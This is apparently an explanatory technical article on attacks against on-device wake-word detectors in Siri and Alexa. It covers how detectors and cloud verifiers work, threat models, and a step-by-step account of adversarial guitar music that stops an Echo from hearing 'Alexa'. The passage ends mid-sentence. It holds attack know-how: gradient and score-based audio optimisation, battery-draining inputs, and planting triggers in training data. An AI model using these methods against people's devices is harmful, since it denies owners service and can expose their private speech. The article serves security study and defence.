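# Security of on-device wake-word and keyword detection against adversarial audio

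## How a device listens for a wake word

Wake-word detection is the automatic recognition of a word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", that makes a voice assistant start processing speech. It is a form of keyword spotting, which detects any of a small, fixed set of words in continuous audio. Phones, smart speakers, watches and some household appliances run a keyword spotter on an internal chip whenever the feature is switched on, and anyone who makes a sound near the microphone supplies its input.

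Detecting the wake word in the cloud would require every device to send all of its audio continuously, which *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes as impractical because of cost and privacy. Network delays also vary, and people expect a quick sign that the device has caught the word. So a small model runs continuously on the device, which starts sending audio to a server only after the model triggers.

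Running the detector on the device gives the model to anyone who buys, borrows or steals the device. Moving speech recognition from the cloud to the device may therefore make two attacks easier: adversarial audio (sound designed to make a speech model err in a way the attacker wants) and model extraction (obtaining a deployed model's weights, or a working copy of its behaviour). Wake-word detection is an awkward test of this idea because, according to Warden, it never made sense to run it in the cloud. Only the recognition of what the speaker says after the wake word can move to the device.

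### From sound to a yes or no

Apple's 2017 engineering article *Hey Siri* describes how a commercial detector processes sound. The microphone turns each second of sound into 16,000 samples, each a number giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. A spectrum-analysis stage converts these samples into frames, each recording how much energy the sound holds at each pitch over about 0.01 seconds, so one second becomes roughly 100 frames. In many systems the frames overlap. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Samples for Training Wake-Up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words*, used frames 50 milliseconds long that start every 12.5 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames share three quarters of their sound.

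A raw spectrum carries more detail than the task needs, so the next stage pools the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which follows human hearing, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The systems reviewed in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) use 20 to 128 bands, and performance depends little on the number unless the bands become very coarse. Some designs compress further with a discrete cosine transform, which yields mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. The keyword task in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a test suite for machine learning on very small chips, reduces a clip of 16,000 samples to a 49-by-10 grid of 490 numbers, so two recordings that a person could tell apart may yield nearly the same grid.

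Apple's network then takes about twenty frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound, and outputs a probability for each of about twenty sound classes. Most of the classes are fragments of the phrase "Hey Siri" (the beginning, middle and end of each speech sound), and the others cover silence and all other speech. Wang and colleagues used a longer window of 121 frames, about a second and a half, which holds the whole wake phrase, so their network outputs one probability that the phrase is present.

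These outputs fluctuate from frame to frame, and acting on the highest one at each moment works badly. López-Espejo and colleagues explain that the detector can count the same word twice if successive windows overlap, while a word can be split between windows that do not overlap, leaving too little evidence in either. The usual remedy is to average each class's score over recent frames and block a second trigger for a short time after the first. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017) also requires the keyword's sounds to appear in the right order, and its score is the largest product of the averaged values that meets this condition.

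Apple reaches the same end by adding up evidence along the phrase. Writing q(i, t) for the network's log score for the i-th sound of the phrase at time t, the running total is

F(i, t) = max[ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) ] + q(i, t)

where s(i) is a cost for staying on the same sound and m(i−1) a cost for moving on from the previous one. The detector keeps whichever history scores better. When the total for the last sound of the phrase, F(I, t), exceeds a threshold, Siri wakes. On this design a brief burst that resembles one syllable achieves little. An attacker has to produce the right evidence in the right order over most of a second, or break up that sequence while somebody is speaking it.

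### Size and power

A model that runs all day has to be small. *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues, 2025) compares six networks with between 4,600 and 55,700 parameters on three microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside appliances and wearables. The team applied quantization, which stores a network's numbers at low precision. They used 8-bit integers, so each parameter takes one byte and the largest network fits in about 56 kB. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the MLPerf Tiny benchmark suite, gives "under 100 kB" as typical for such networks, and the suite's own keyword model takes 52.5 kB. The research models that López-Espejo and colleagues list vary much more in size, from 12,000 to 5.3 million parameters.

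A wake-word detector on a microcontroller has to be small because it has little memory to work with. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists typical boards with between 340 kilobytes and one megabyte of working memory, compared with eight gigabytes in a Samsung Galaxy S24. A phone could hold a far larger detector, but battery life limits the size of one that is always on. Apple's first phones with an always-on detector ran a network of five layers with 32 units each on a low-power auxiliary processor. Only when that network's score passed a threshold did the main processor wake and recheck the sound with a network of five layers with 192 units each. Counting only the connections between hidden layers, the first network had about 4,100 weights and the second about 147,000. The Apple Watch of the time had room for only one network, of intermediate size, which ran only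 after the wearer raised a wrist and was allotted about 5% of the watch's computing budget.

Most energy figures come from chip makers. One of them, Syntiant (2024), claims 43.8 microjoules and 1.5 milliseconds for each run of the MLPerf Tiny keyword task. That would come to about 4.4 milliwatts at 100 runs a second, and less than half a milliwatt at ten. The suite's 2021 rules leave feature extraction out of the measurement, so a whole detector draws more. *An Experimental Analysis of the Power Consumption of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) measured several keyword models on a Raspberry Pi, a general-purpose hobbyist's computer, which draws 1.9 watts when idle, over 400 times the 4.4 milliwatts calculated above. It also found that the number of multiplications in a model predicts its energy use fairly well. A defence that ran the network ten times on altered copies of the same sound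 would thus use about ten times the network's energy, which may be too much for a device limited to a few milliwatts.

### Missed detections and false activations

A detector can go wrong in two ways. In a missed detection somebody says the wake word and the detector does not respond. In a false activation the detector responds although nobody addressed the device. Three measures summarise the counts:

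- Recall is the share of genuine wake words that the detector catches.
- Precision is the share of its activations that are genuine.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false activations + missed).

The threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that five genuine utterances score 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.55, while five other sounds score 0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. (The numbers are invented.)

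| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False activations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 75% |

F1 is highest at the lowest threshold here, but a manufacturer might well pick the highest threshold. A false activation can send a private conversation to a server, whereas after a missed one the user only has to repeat the wake word. López-Espejo and colleagues describe a score that reflects this preference by multiplying the false-activation rate by a weight such as 999.9 before adding the miss rate. They also warn against using plain accuracy. Almost everything a microphone picks up is something other than the wake word, so a detector that never fires is right almost all the time.

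A wake-word detector needs a very low error rate per decision because it makes so many decisions. One that computes a decision 100 times a second makes 8.64 million a day, so one false activation a day is an error rate of about 1.2 in 10 million. Apple wanted to measure rates as low as one false activation a week, or about 1.7 in 100 million at the same decision rate, and needed thousands of hours of recordings to do it. Engineers usually quote false activations per hour instead, because decisions a hundredth of a second apart rest on nearly the same sound and are far from independent trials. They quote missed detections as a share of attempts, so the two figures have different units and cannot simply be averaged.

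Rates like these hold for the sounds in the test set. Wang and colleagues built a detector that missed only 0.417% of wake words on ordinary speech, at a threshold that allowed one false activation an hour. They then added recordings of 30 speakers saying phrases close to the Mandarin wake phrase "ni hao, mi ya", such as "ni hao mi". On this test, the detector missed 68.60% of genuine wake words, even with twenty false activations allowed an hour. Training on imitations of the confusing phrases, together with a method for handling the difference between synthetic and real speech, reduced the miss rate to 9.81%. No household produces near misses as often as that test did, but the phrases were ordinary speech that nobody had tuned against the network. A low error rate on everyday sound is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will handle sound chosen to fool it.

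The threshold also affects which attack is easier. With a strict threshold, many genuine utterances score only just above it, so a little interference can push them under, while a lenient threshold makes it easier for an attacker to wake the device. Apple's 2017 design used both settings. When a score fell slightly short, the detector lowered the threshold for a few seconds in case the user tried again. This would presumably also help an attacker who plays a nearly good enough sound twice.

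### The Speech Commands recordings

Companies keep most wake-word recordings private, so much of the published research uses Warden's Speech Commands, a free dataset from Google. Its second version contains 105,829 clips from 2,618 speakers. Each clip lasts a second or less and contains one of 35 English words. Volunteers and some paid contributors recorded the clips on phones and laptops wherever they were. In the standard test, a model sorts clips into twelve classes: ten commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go"), an unknown word, and silence. Warden's baseline classified 88.2% of clips correctly in 2018. By 2021, the best model in a comparison by López-Espejo and colleagues had reached 98.7%.

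Those scores overstate how well the models work as detectors. Each class makes up a twelfth of the test, while a real microphone picks up mostly silence and irrelevant talk, and the test clips are already cut around each word. When Warden ran the same baseline over ten minutes of continuous audio, it matched 49.0% of the words. López-Espejo and colleagues make the same criticism, though in their experience models that do well on clips also tend to do well on streams. The difference between clips and streams matters more for adversarial audio. Experiments on Speech Commands often show only that a model choosing among twelve classes labels an altered "yes" as "no", which doesn't establish that the attack would stop a smart speaker in a kitchen from responding. Benchmarks have begun to test detection on continuous audio. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* now include a streaming wake-word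 task, built partly from Speech Commands, which allows at most eight false activations and eight misses.

### Adversarial audio as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Let x be a recording, y its correct label and f the model, and let the loss L(f(x), y) be a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker looks for a change d that solves

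maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d in S

where S is the set of permitted changes. The set keeps the problem honest, since anyone can defeat a detector by drowning it in noise. A common choice limits how far each sample may move. With 16-bit audio and a limit of 1% of full scale, every one of the 16,000 samples in a second may shift by at most 328 steps out of 32,768. Other sets limit overall loudness or require the change to pass for music. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "wake word present", the problem becomes minimising L(f(x + d), t) for that target t.

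Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search. The attacker begins with no change, or a small random one, and computes the gradient, which tells for every sample whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every sample then moves a small step in the harmful direction. If the result has left the permitted set, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point (the projection), and repeats the whole step, often hundreds of times. In one line:

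d ← P[ d + a · sign(∇L(f(x + d), y)) ]

Here a is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to d, and P is the projection onto S. The step increases the loss, so "descent" is a slight misnomer. The fast gradient sign method, which López-Espejo and colleagues mention, takes a single step of this kind. They report that retraining one keyword model on clips altered this way sharply reduced both its misses and its false activations.

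Wang and colleagues score a recording by the highest probability over all its windows, and many detectors similarly trigger as soon as the score at any moment passes the threshold. An attacker can therefore wake such a device by pushing a single window over the threshold, but to stop it from waking, the attacker must keep every window that covers the spoken word below the threshold, without knowing when the user will speak. An attack over the air, where a loudspeaker plays the sound and the device's microphone picks it up, must also work despite the room's echoes and noise.

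Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's structure and weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's response, which on a smart speaker may be just a light turning on. This attacker can train a surrogate model to behave like the target, then run projected gradient descent on the surrogate. The attack succeeds only if it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

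Running a model on the device may not give attackers full white-box access. Apps ship their models in a form that can compute outputs but not gradients. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI that runs on phones, describes it as difficult to build white-box attacks on such models that outperform attacks developed on a similar model. In one attack it covers, the attackers identified the public model an app's developers had started from and developed the attack on a closely related model. This method worked against 38 of 53 Android apps of this type. A detector like Apple's, trained on labels from the company's own recogniser, may have no public parent model for attackers to identify.

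### Where the attacker stands

An attack depends on both the attacker's access to the model and their means of delivering the audio. The most widely available means is to play a sound in the room near the microphone, which can come from a guest, a television advertisement or a video on somebody else's phone. This kind of attacker doesn't need to touch the device and normally has black-box access to the model at best.

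An attacker can also use the device's own speaker, by getting it to play a chosen song, advertisement or voice message. The distance from speaker to microphone is then short and fixed, which removes some of the uncertainty about the room. However, many smart speakers subtract their own playback from the microphone signal so they can detect commands over music, and the attack must still work after that subtraction.

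Malicious software on the device can attack the detector without playing any sound. Depending on its permissions, it might feed the detector a digital audio file, read the model from storage or replace it. A phone's operating system restricts these actions, but many microcontrollers have no such barrier. Huckelberry and colleagues exclude trusted execution environments (parts of the processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read) from their survey of tiny devices because many of the chips do not support them.

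Some attackers act before the device exists by influencing its training data, perhaps to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Most clips in the Speech Commands dataset came from an open website. Software discarded the quiet ones, and a single paid worker typed the word they heard in each of the rest. A faint tone added as a trigger behind a correctly spoken "stop" would probably have passed both checks.

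In the last position, the attacker has physical possession of the device. An owner, thief or researcher can open the case, connect to debugging pins, measure power consumption or overwrite the memory. Huckelberry and colleagues rated such attacks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale from 0 to 10. Reading out the memory scored 4.6 and overwriting it 6.1, while adversarial examples and model extraction each scored 4.2, all in the medium range. The ratings assume that the attacker needs physical access, which lowers the scores. They therefore understate the risk of attacks through a microphone, because sound can reach it from across a room.

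It also treats the positions as separate, but one attacker can hold two of them in turn. Every unit of a product may carry the same detector, so an attacker can buy one, spend months recovering its model, design a sound using that model, and play it to a unit in someone else's home. This is how on-device models would make adversarial audio easier, but the attacker must extract the weights from the purchased unit, use them to build a better attack than a surrogate model would have given, and make that attack work over the air on another unit.

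## What Siri and Alexa process on the device and what they send away

An attacker who buys a phone or smart speaker can directly inspect only the parts of the assistant that run on it. On a recent iPhone, those parts include every check that decides whether somebody has addressed Siri. For the Echo, however, Amazon has run the last check on the wake word on its own servers since 2017.

### Siri's checks

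According to an Apple article on recognising the owner's voice, "Hey Siri" worked on the iPhone 6 only while the phone was charging. The iPhone 6S introduced the always-on processor. Apple described the whole chain of checks again for iOS 17, its 2023 phone software, which responds to "Siri" alone as well as "Hey Siri".

That processor still runs a small network that scores fragments of the trigger phrase, now with only four bits per weight. Apple tunes this detector to let doubtful sounds through and discard everything else. The larger network on the main processor then rechecks the whole segment at once. Apple trained it partly on phrases that resemble the trigger so that it can reject them.

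On personal devices such as the iPhone, another network then compares the voice with five phrases that the owner recorded during set-up. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* reports that this kind of speaker check cut false activations by a factor of five to ten and raised the rate of missed detections by less than one percentage point. The check works so well because most false activations come from television, radio and other people.

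The phone then checks the request itself with three more models. The first uses the speech recogniser's competing transcriptions, because a real request usually produces fewer plausible alternatives than background noise does. The second uses only the audio, and the third uses the transcript and can reject a sentence that merely mentions Siri.

In 2017 this final recheck happened mainly on a server. If Apple's main recogniser transcribed the audio as "Hey Seriously", the server signalled the phone to go back to sleep. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) found that all the major vendors, including Apple, still rechecked the wake word in the cloud. The detector had always run on the device, and by iOS 17 the whole trigger system did, including the final recheck, provided the device was recent enough to recognise speech by itself. An attacker can therefore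 obtain every model that a sound must get past by buying a recent iPhone, but not the victim's voice profile, which stays on the victim's phone.

### Alexa's checks

Schönherr and colleagues gained full control of a first-generation Echo's operating system and decrypted its traffic with Amazon. An Echo runs on mains power, so it has less need for a separate low-power listening chip. On this Echo, the wake-word detector used about half of the main processor's time. Its model for the wake word "Computer" was just under 2 MB, far larger than the keyword models that fit on a microcontroller.

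The detector scored each sound from 0 to 1. A score above 0.57 counted as the wake word, but the threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call. The software classed scores between 0.1 and the threshold as near misses, and for these the light stayed off and no audio left the device. Before streaming anything, the Echo also compared the sound with 50 stored acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current Amazon advertisements, so that a commercial containing the word "Alexa" would not trigger it.

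From this point Amazon's servers take part. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, written for manufacturers that build Alexa into their own products, and the Echo measurements together give the following sequence:

1. The device streams audio from half a second before the wake word, along with the positions at which it believes the word starts and ends. At 16,000 samples a second, the start is always sample 8,000.
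2. A larger model on the server examines the marked stretch of sound.
3. If that model does not find the wake word, the server discards the utterance and tells the device to stop streaming. The light goes off after one or two seconds. By then the Echo has uploaded at least one to two seconds of sound.
4. If the model does find the wake word, the device keeps streaming the request until the server tells it to stop. A mistake at this stage can easily send ten seconds or more of private speech to Amazon.

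Besides being larger, the server's model has the advantage of using the sound that follows the wake word. *Building a Robust Word-Level Wakeword Verification Network* (Kumar, Rodehorst and colleagues) describes an Amazon verifier that takes just under two seconds of audio, including 1.45 seconds after the estimated start of the word. Cutting those 1.45 seconds to 0.85 raised false activations by 14.5%, and by 30.5% on audio from simpler detectors, which locate the word less accurately.

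A detector that always waited for more speech before deciding would delay every response. At Apple, Sigtia, Bridle and colleagues (2020) developed a system that accepts clear cases at once and waits for more speech only when the score is marginal. By delaying 3% of the genuine triggers it detected, the system reduced missed detections by 66%.

| System | Where the check runs | What it can reject |
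|---|---|---|
| Siri | Always-on processor | Sound unlike the trigger phrase |
| Siri | Main processor | Phrases that resemble the trigger |
| Siri | On the device, personal devices only | Other people's voices |
| Siri | On the device in recent models | Noise, and talk not meant for Siri |
| Alexa | Echo's main processor | Sound that scores below the threshold |
| Alexa | Echo, list of 50 fingerprints | Current advertisements |
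| Alexa | Cloud | Words such as "Alexis" or "election" |
| Alexa | Cloud, larger fingerprint list | Other known broadcasts |

### How much a second stage helps

*Robust Wake-Up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles* (2023) explains that a model light enough to run continuously usually strikes a poor balance between missed detections and false activations. Second-stage verification lets engineers set a low threshold on the light model, so that it misses fewer wake words, and a higher one on the verifier to reject false activations.

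Companies mostly publish the reduction in false activations from a second check as a percentage, without disclosing the underlying rate. *Monophone-based Background Modeling for Two-stage On-device Wake Word Detection* (Wu, Panchapagesan and colleagues, 2018) reports that a second classifier on the device removed about 67% of the false activations that Amazon's first classifier let through. The cloud verifier by Kumar and colleagues produced 54.6% fewer false activations than an older two-stage model, and 59.9% fewer on audio with poorly located wake words. *Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019) shows Alexa as a flat line on a chart of the two error rates because Amazon does not publish its false-activation rate.

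The gain depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Let r be the first model's false activations per day, and p the share of these that the second model also accepts. The assistant then responds falsely r × p times a day. As an invented example, suppose the first model activates falsely once an hour and the second wrongly accepts 1 in 100 sounds that lack the wake word. If the errors are independent, the second model is no more likely to accept a sound that the first wrongly accepted than any other sound without the wake word, so p is 1%.

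| Errors of the two models | p | False activations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.24 |
| Half of the first model's errors shared | 50% | 12 |
| All of the first model's errors shared | 100% | 24 |

If the two models make errors independently, the household gets a false activation about every four days. If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, the household gets one every two hours, although the second model's error rate on sounds in general may be almost the same in both cases.

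Real systems can come close to the middle row. Schönherr and colleagues played television shows, news and speech recordings to smart speakers and collected the sounds that woke them by mistake. The cloud also accepted about half of these sounds, depending on the wake word, but Microsoft's cloud accepted only 8 of the 197 that woke Cortana. The team could not see the servers' decisions, so it inferred them mainly from whether the speaker's light stayed on for more than two seconds. A verifier that accepted half of all ordinary sounds would be useless, so where the cloud accepted about half, it must make many of the same errors as the device.

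The first model and the verifier will inevitably make some of the same errors, even with separate thresholds, because a phrase that resembles "Alexa" resembles it to both. Training adds to this overlap. Apple says its speech recogniser tends to detect the trigger phrase when nobody said it, because the phrase is so common in the training data. This is one reason Apple added the check that uses sound alone. The 2023 ensemble saves computation by giving the verifier features that the first model has already computed, along with features from a different kind of classifier. An adversarial sound that distorts the first model's features would therefore also distort part of the verifier's input.

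Using different evidence is one way to make errors more independent. In *An Audio-Based Wakeword-Independent Verification System*, Wang, Kumar and colleagues built an Amazon verifier that ignores the wake word and uses only the half second of audio on either side of it to judge whether somebody was addressing the device. They trained it on "Alexa" and "Echo" and tested it on "Amazon" and "Computer", where it performed about as well as models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples of the new word. It often failed when the speaker paused after the wake word or when other people were talking. An attacker could supply convincing surrounding audio by following the false wake word with a normal command, so the check would mainly help against accidental activations.

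Missed detections, by contrast, are lowest when both models miss the same utterances. If two models each miss 5% of genuine wake words independently, together they miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If they miss exactly the same utterances, the total stays at 5%. The *Cascade Architecture* paper therefore recommends training both detectors on the same data and giving them similar miss rates, which keeps the combined miss rate close to that of the second detector alone. Training on the same data probably makes both misses and false activations overlap, though ideally only the misses would.

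An attacker has to fool every detection stage to wake the assistant with a sound that isn't the wake word, but only one stage to keep it from responding to the real wake word. The always-on detector is usually the smallest model in the chain, and if it rejects the wake word on an iPhone or Echo, no later stage can correct the mistake. Xiaomi's speaker may be an exception. Schönherr and colleagues found that it seemed to upload sounds it had narrowly rejected so that the cloud could reverse the decision, and that it did so without switching on its light. This design could recover some missed wake words, but it would also send away speech that the local model had rejected.

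Verification also does little against an attacker who plays a recording of somebody saying "Alexa", because the recording contains the wake word and the models correctly detect it. A speaker check might reject the voice, but a similar voice or a recording can fool it. Smart speakers also don't use speaker checks to decide whether to wake, because guests are meant to be able to use the device.

Using a larger second detector to verify the first one's detections also gives attackers a way to waste power. According to the *Cascade Architecture* paper, the second detector briefly draws 10 to 100 times as much current as the first each time it runs. Sounds that repeatedly pass the first detector and fail the second could drain a phone's battery without waking the assistant.

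### Why speech recognition moved onto devices, and partly back

Vendors ran wake-word detection on the device from the start for cost and privacy reasons. They sent whole sentences to the cloud for recognition because early smart speakers lacked the computing power and storage to do it locally.

Better chips let vendors move some of that work onto the device too. In 2020 Amazon introduced an Echo with the AZ1, a neural-network processor developed with the chip maker MediaTek. The purpose was to answer faster, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon builds custom AZ1 ‘neural edge’ processor into its new Echo speaker* (2020), because earlier speakers had to send each command to the cloud and wait. Amazon's *On-device speech processing makes Alexa faster, lower-bandwidth* also cites lower data use and better service in cars and other places with unreliable connections. Recognising requests on the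 device also reduces the load on Amazon's servers, although Amazon does not list that as a reason.

Amazon had to shrink its speech recognition models to less than 1% of their cloud size to fit them onto an Echo. Its engineers used a million hours of speech to train a small network to imitate a large one. They also prepared the weights for quantization during training and pushed many of them to zero so the chip could skip multiplying by them.

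Amazon then let some customers choose to have their requests processed locally. According to Amazon, the Echo turned speech into a lattice, a graph of possible words with their probabilities, and sent that to the cloud, where a larger language model chose among the candidates. The recording stayed on the device, but the cloud still received a fairly good guess at what the customer had said. SlashGear's *Amazon Skips The Cloud With Local Alexa Processing* went further than Amazon's account and told readers that their commands could avoid the cloud completely. An attacker with the device would have had the speech recogniser but not the language model that settled the final wording.

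Amazon ended support for its "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option on March 28, 2025. The change affected the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon’s Echo is ending its ‘Do Not Send Voice Recordings’ feature* (2025). In an email earlier that month to customers who had switched the option on, Amazon explained that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud", as quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Customers who did nothing would move to a setting under which Amazon receives their recordings but does not save them.

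After the withdrawal, those devices went back to using the cloud for full speech recognition, but they still detected the wake word locally. If local processing makes attacks easier, Amazon's decision made the speech recogniser less exposed but did not change the exposure of the wake-word detector.

Newer products differ in how much processing they do on the device. *Amazon’s AZ3 Chips Help Advance Voice-First AI Agentic UX*, an article by the technology consultancy Futurum Group, describes chips that reduce the need for cloud processing in Alexa+, Amazon's generative assistant. The AZ3 Pro can run language models on the device. It could presumably run a strong wake-word verifier too, but that doesn't show that Amazon has moved its own verifier out of the cloud. Google had a phone that transcribed speech without a connection by 2019, yet a year later its smart speaker still relied on the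 cloud to confirm the wake word. Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation program, lets users run both the wake-word detector and the speech recogniser on their own hardware. Its models are open, so an attacker can download them without having to extract them from a device.

### What the vendor gives up

A model on a customer's device is outside its developer's control, as *SoK* points out, and the Echo study shows some of the consequences. Schönherr and colleagues used a published method to take over the speaker, then found its thresholds, its wake-word models and its list of fingerprints. Access to the detector's score, and not just to the light, would be especially useful for designing adversarial audio. Someone who can read the score can see that a small change to a sound raised it from, say, 0.31 to 0.42, and keep the change. Repeating this many times can produce a successful sound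 without any gradient. The cloud verifier gives away much less, since the attacker sees only whether it accepted the sound. (Copying the model file itself is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

The vendor also cannot watch or limit these experiments. A server can count requests and block a customer who sends thousands of odd ones, but an Echo sends no audio to Amazon after a near miss. An attacker can therefore test sounds all day and appear in Amazon's records only when a sound succeeds. Apple's 2017 article describes a similar limit. Apple estimated false activations every week from a sample of real use, but it could examine sounds just below the threshold only on devices its own staff carried.

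If a broadcast wakes many Echos at once, Amazon's servers detect a spike in activations with the same fingerprint, which no single device could detect, and signal the devices to stop. This could end an attack through a television advertisement within seconds, but it would do little against a sound played in one home. The fingerprints are also not fully reliable, because the Echo sometimes reported matches with commercials that were not in its database.

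The wake-word detector and the cloud speech models also differ in how they are updated. Li and colleagues cite Hoffmeister, of Amazon, as saying that the company retrained its cloud models very often, but updated its wake-word models much less often and with more difficulty. If so, an attack on the detector would stay useful for longer. However, the claim is second-hand and seven years old, and other evidence suggests that the difficulty is mostly in preparing an update. Apple wrote in 2017 that its servers could send new acoustic models to the detector, and that training one took about a day. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues bought in February 2017 was running firmware from October 2019.

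Preparing an update is harder than training one network because that Echo's software had models for four wake words, two types of device and four combinations of language and region. That makes up to 32 versions, and each needs testing for very rare errors. A cloud verifier can serve many devices, and Kumar and colleagues designed theirs to work with detectors of very different quality. Amazon can therefore improve the verifier without changing the speakers, but this only helps with sounds that the speakers send. Amazon could also respond to a known recording faster than by preparing a new model, because it replaced about 40 of the 50 fingerprints on the Echo roughly every week. Adding the fingerprint of an adversarial recording might stop that recording from waking the Echo. It would not help against a sound that keeps the detector from responding, because the Echo checks the fingerprints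 only after the detector has accepted a sound.

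## Music that stops an Amazon Echo from hearing its name

In 2019 Li and colleagues generated synthetic guitar music that kept an Amazon Echo from responding when somebody nearby said "Alexa". This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable without stealing data or issuing commands. It targets the on-device detector, so Amazon's later checks never run.

Li and colleagues first tried adversarial recordings from earlier studies on Alexa and Siri, but both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly. They then chose the wake-word detector, which looked more promising because it is small and Amazon reportedly updates it less often than its cloud models. Comparing the two attacks gives only limited support to the claim that on-device models are easier to fool, because the attacks had different targets and goals. Other researchers had designed the earlier recordings to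 fool different recognisers, such as Mozilla's, and often to produce one particular false sentence. Li and colleagues designed their music against an imitation of Alexa's own detector, and the music only had to make the detector miss a word.

### An imitation built from Amazon's papers

The team trained a surrogate model using designs that Amazon's engineers had published. They did not extract the Echo's real weights, and they judged it impractical to estimate the gradient from the Echo itself, because that would have required playing it thousands of slightly different sounds.

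Their main source was Guo, Kumatani and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Delayed Bottleneck Highway Networks Using A DFT Feature for Keyword Spotting*. The surrogate processes sound in five steps:

1. A discrete Fourier transform turns each short frame of sound into a spectrum, which the network receives without the usual pooling into mel bands.
2. Four "highway" layers, which can pass part of their input through unchanged, extract features from the frame.
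3. A narrow layer, the bottleneck, compresses these features into fewer numbers.
4. A context window joins the compressed features of neighbouring frames.
5. Six more highway layers decide whether the wake word is present.

There are few public recordings of people saying "Alexa", so the team first trained the network on three large collections of ordinary speech. They then adapted it to the six speech sounds of "Alexa" using 100 recordings from ten people, six of whom were not native English speakers. They varied the speed, tempo and volume of these recordings to make 2,000 examples, then inserted the examples, along with other speech, at random points in ten-second clips of background sound.

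In a room without music, the surrogate caught 91% of wake words and the Echo 92%. Two networks can give the same results on clear speech and still react differently to a small change in the sound, so this match doesn't prove that the models have similar gradients. Li and colleagues expected similar gradients because the architectures were similar, but they had no confirmation that their Echo ran the published design. They called their attack "gray-box" because they knew a good deal about the target but didn't have its weights. The best evidence that the surrogate was close enough is that the music worked about equally well on both models, reducing detection to 9% of wake words on the surrogate and 10% on the Echo.

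The attackers therefore got what they needed from Amazon's publications, which they could have used in the same way if the detector had run on a server. Having an Echo at home also let them test the music as often as they liked.

### Why the attack uses guitar notes

The standard attack changes every sample of a recording separately, which usually adds a faint hiss. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues argue that such noise is too fragile for a real home, where the sounds of a fish tank and a clock can cancel its effect. They changed only the pitch and volume of the notes in a melody and kept the length of each note fixed. This gives the attacker much less to adjust, but a loudspeaker can reproduce notes well and people may take them for background music.

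To produce the notes, the team used the Karplus–Strong algorithm, a simple simulation of a plucked string. It starts with D random numbers, which represent the pluck. Each later sample then comes from two samples about one vibration earlier:

y[n] = g × (y[n−D] + y[n−D−1]) / 2

Here y[n] is the n-th sample of the note, and the factor g makes the sound fade. The pattern repeats about every D samples, which gives the note its pitch. Averaging neighbouring samples removes the highest frequencies first, much as a real string loses its brightness after being plucked.

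D equals the sampling rate divided by the note's frequency. At 16,000 samples a second, D is about 36.4 for the A above middle C (440 vibrations a second). If the algorithm could only use whole numbers, a small change in pitch would either leave the sound unchanged or make it jump, so there would be no useful gradient. The team interpolated between neighbouring samples to make the sound change smoothly with pitch. They could then trace the detector's error back through the network and the synthesiser to each note, and calculate whether raising or lowering its pitch would increase the error.

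The researchers used projected gradient descent, described in the first section, with limits suited to music. They kept the pitch within the range of a piano's 88 keys, from 27.5 to 4,186 vibrations a second, and the volume between 0 and 100 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing).

The disguise was only partly successful. In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer who plays the guitar thought the music sounded more like "surrealistic steel drums" than a guitar. He also found it quite loud and doubted that many people would choose to listen to it.

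### Masking and room reflections

The team tried to make the music less noticeable with psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression relies on the same effect to discard detail that listeners won't miss. For every frequency k, a model of human hearing gives a threshold h(k), below which the speech hides any other sound. If p(k) is the level of the music at that frequency, scaled to match, the penalty is

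M = average over all k of max[ p(k) − h(k), 0 ]

Music 5 decibels above the threshold at some frequency adds 5 to the sum for that frequency, and music below the threshold adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes the notes towards frequencies where the voice is already strong. The detector probably relies on those frequencies too, so the penalty might strengthen the attack as well as disguise it, but the team reports no test without the penalty.

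Masking can't have hidden the music in practice. The masking threshold depends on the speech, so the voice can mask the music only while somebody is talking. An attacker who doesn't know when somebody will talk has to play the music during silences too. In the loudest tests, the music was also as loud as the voice.

Room reflections are a problem for the attacker because the microphone picks up each sound several times. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at 16,000 a second. The room's impulse response r lists the delay and strength of every such copy, and the sound at the microphone is the sum of them all:

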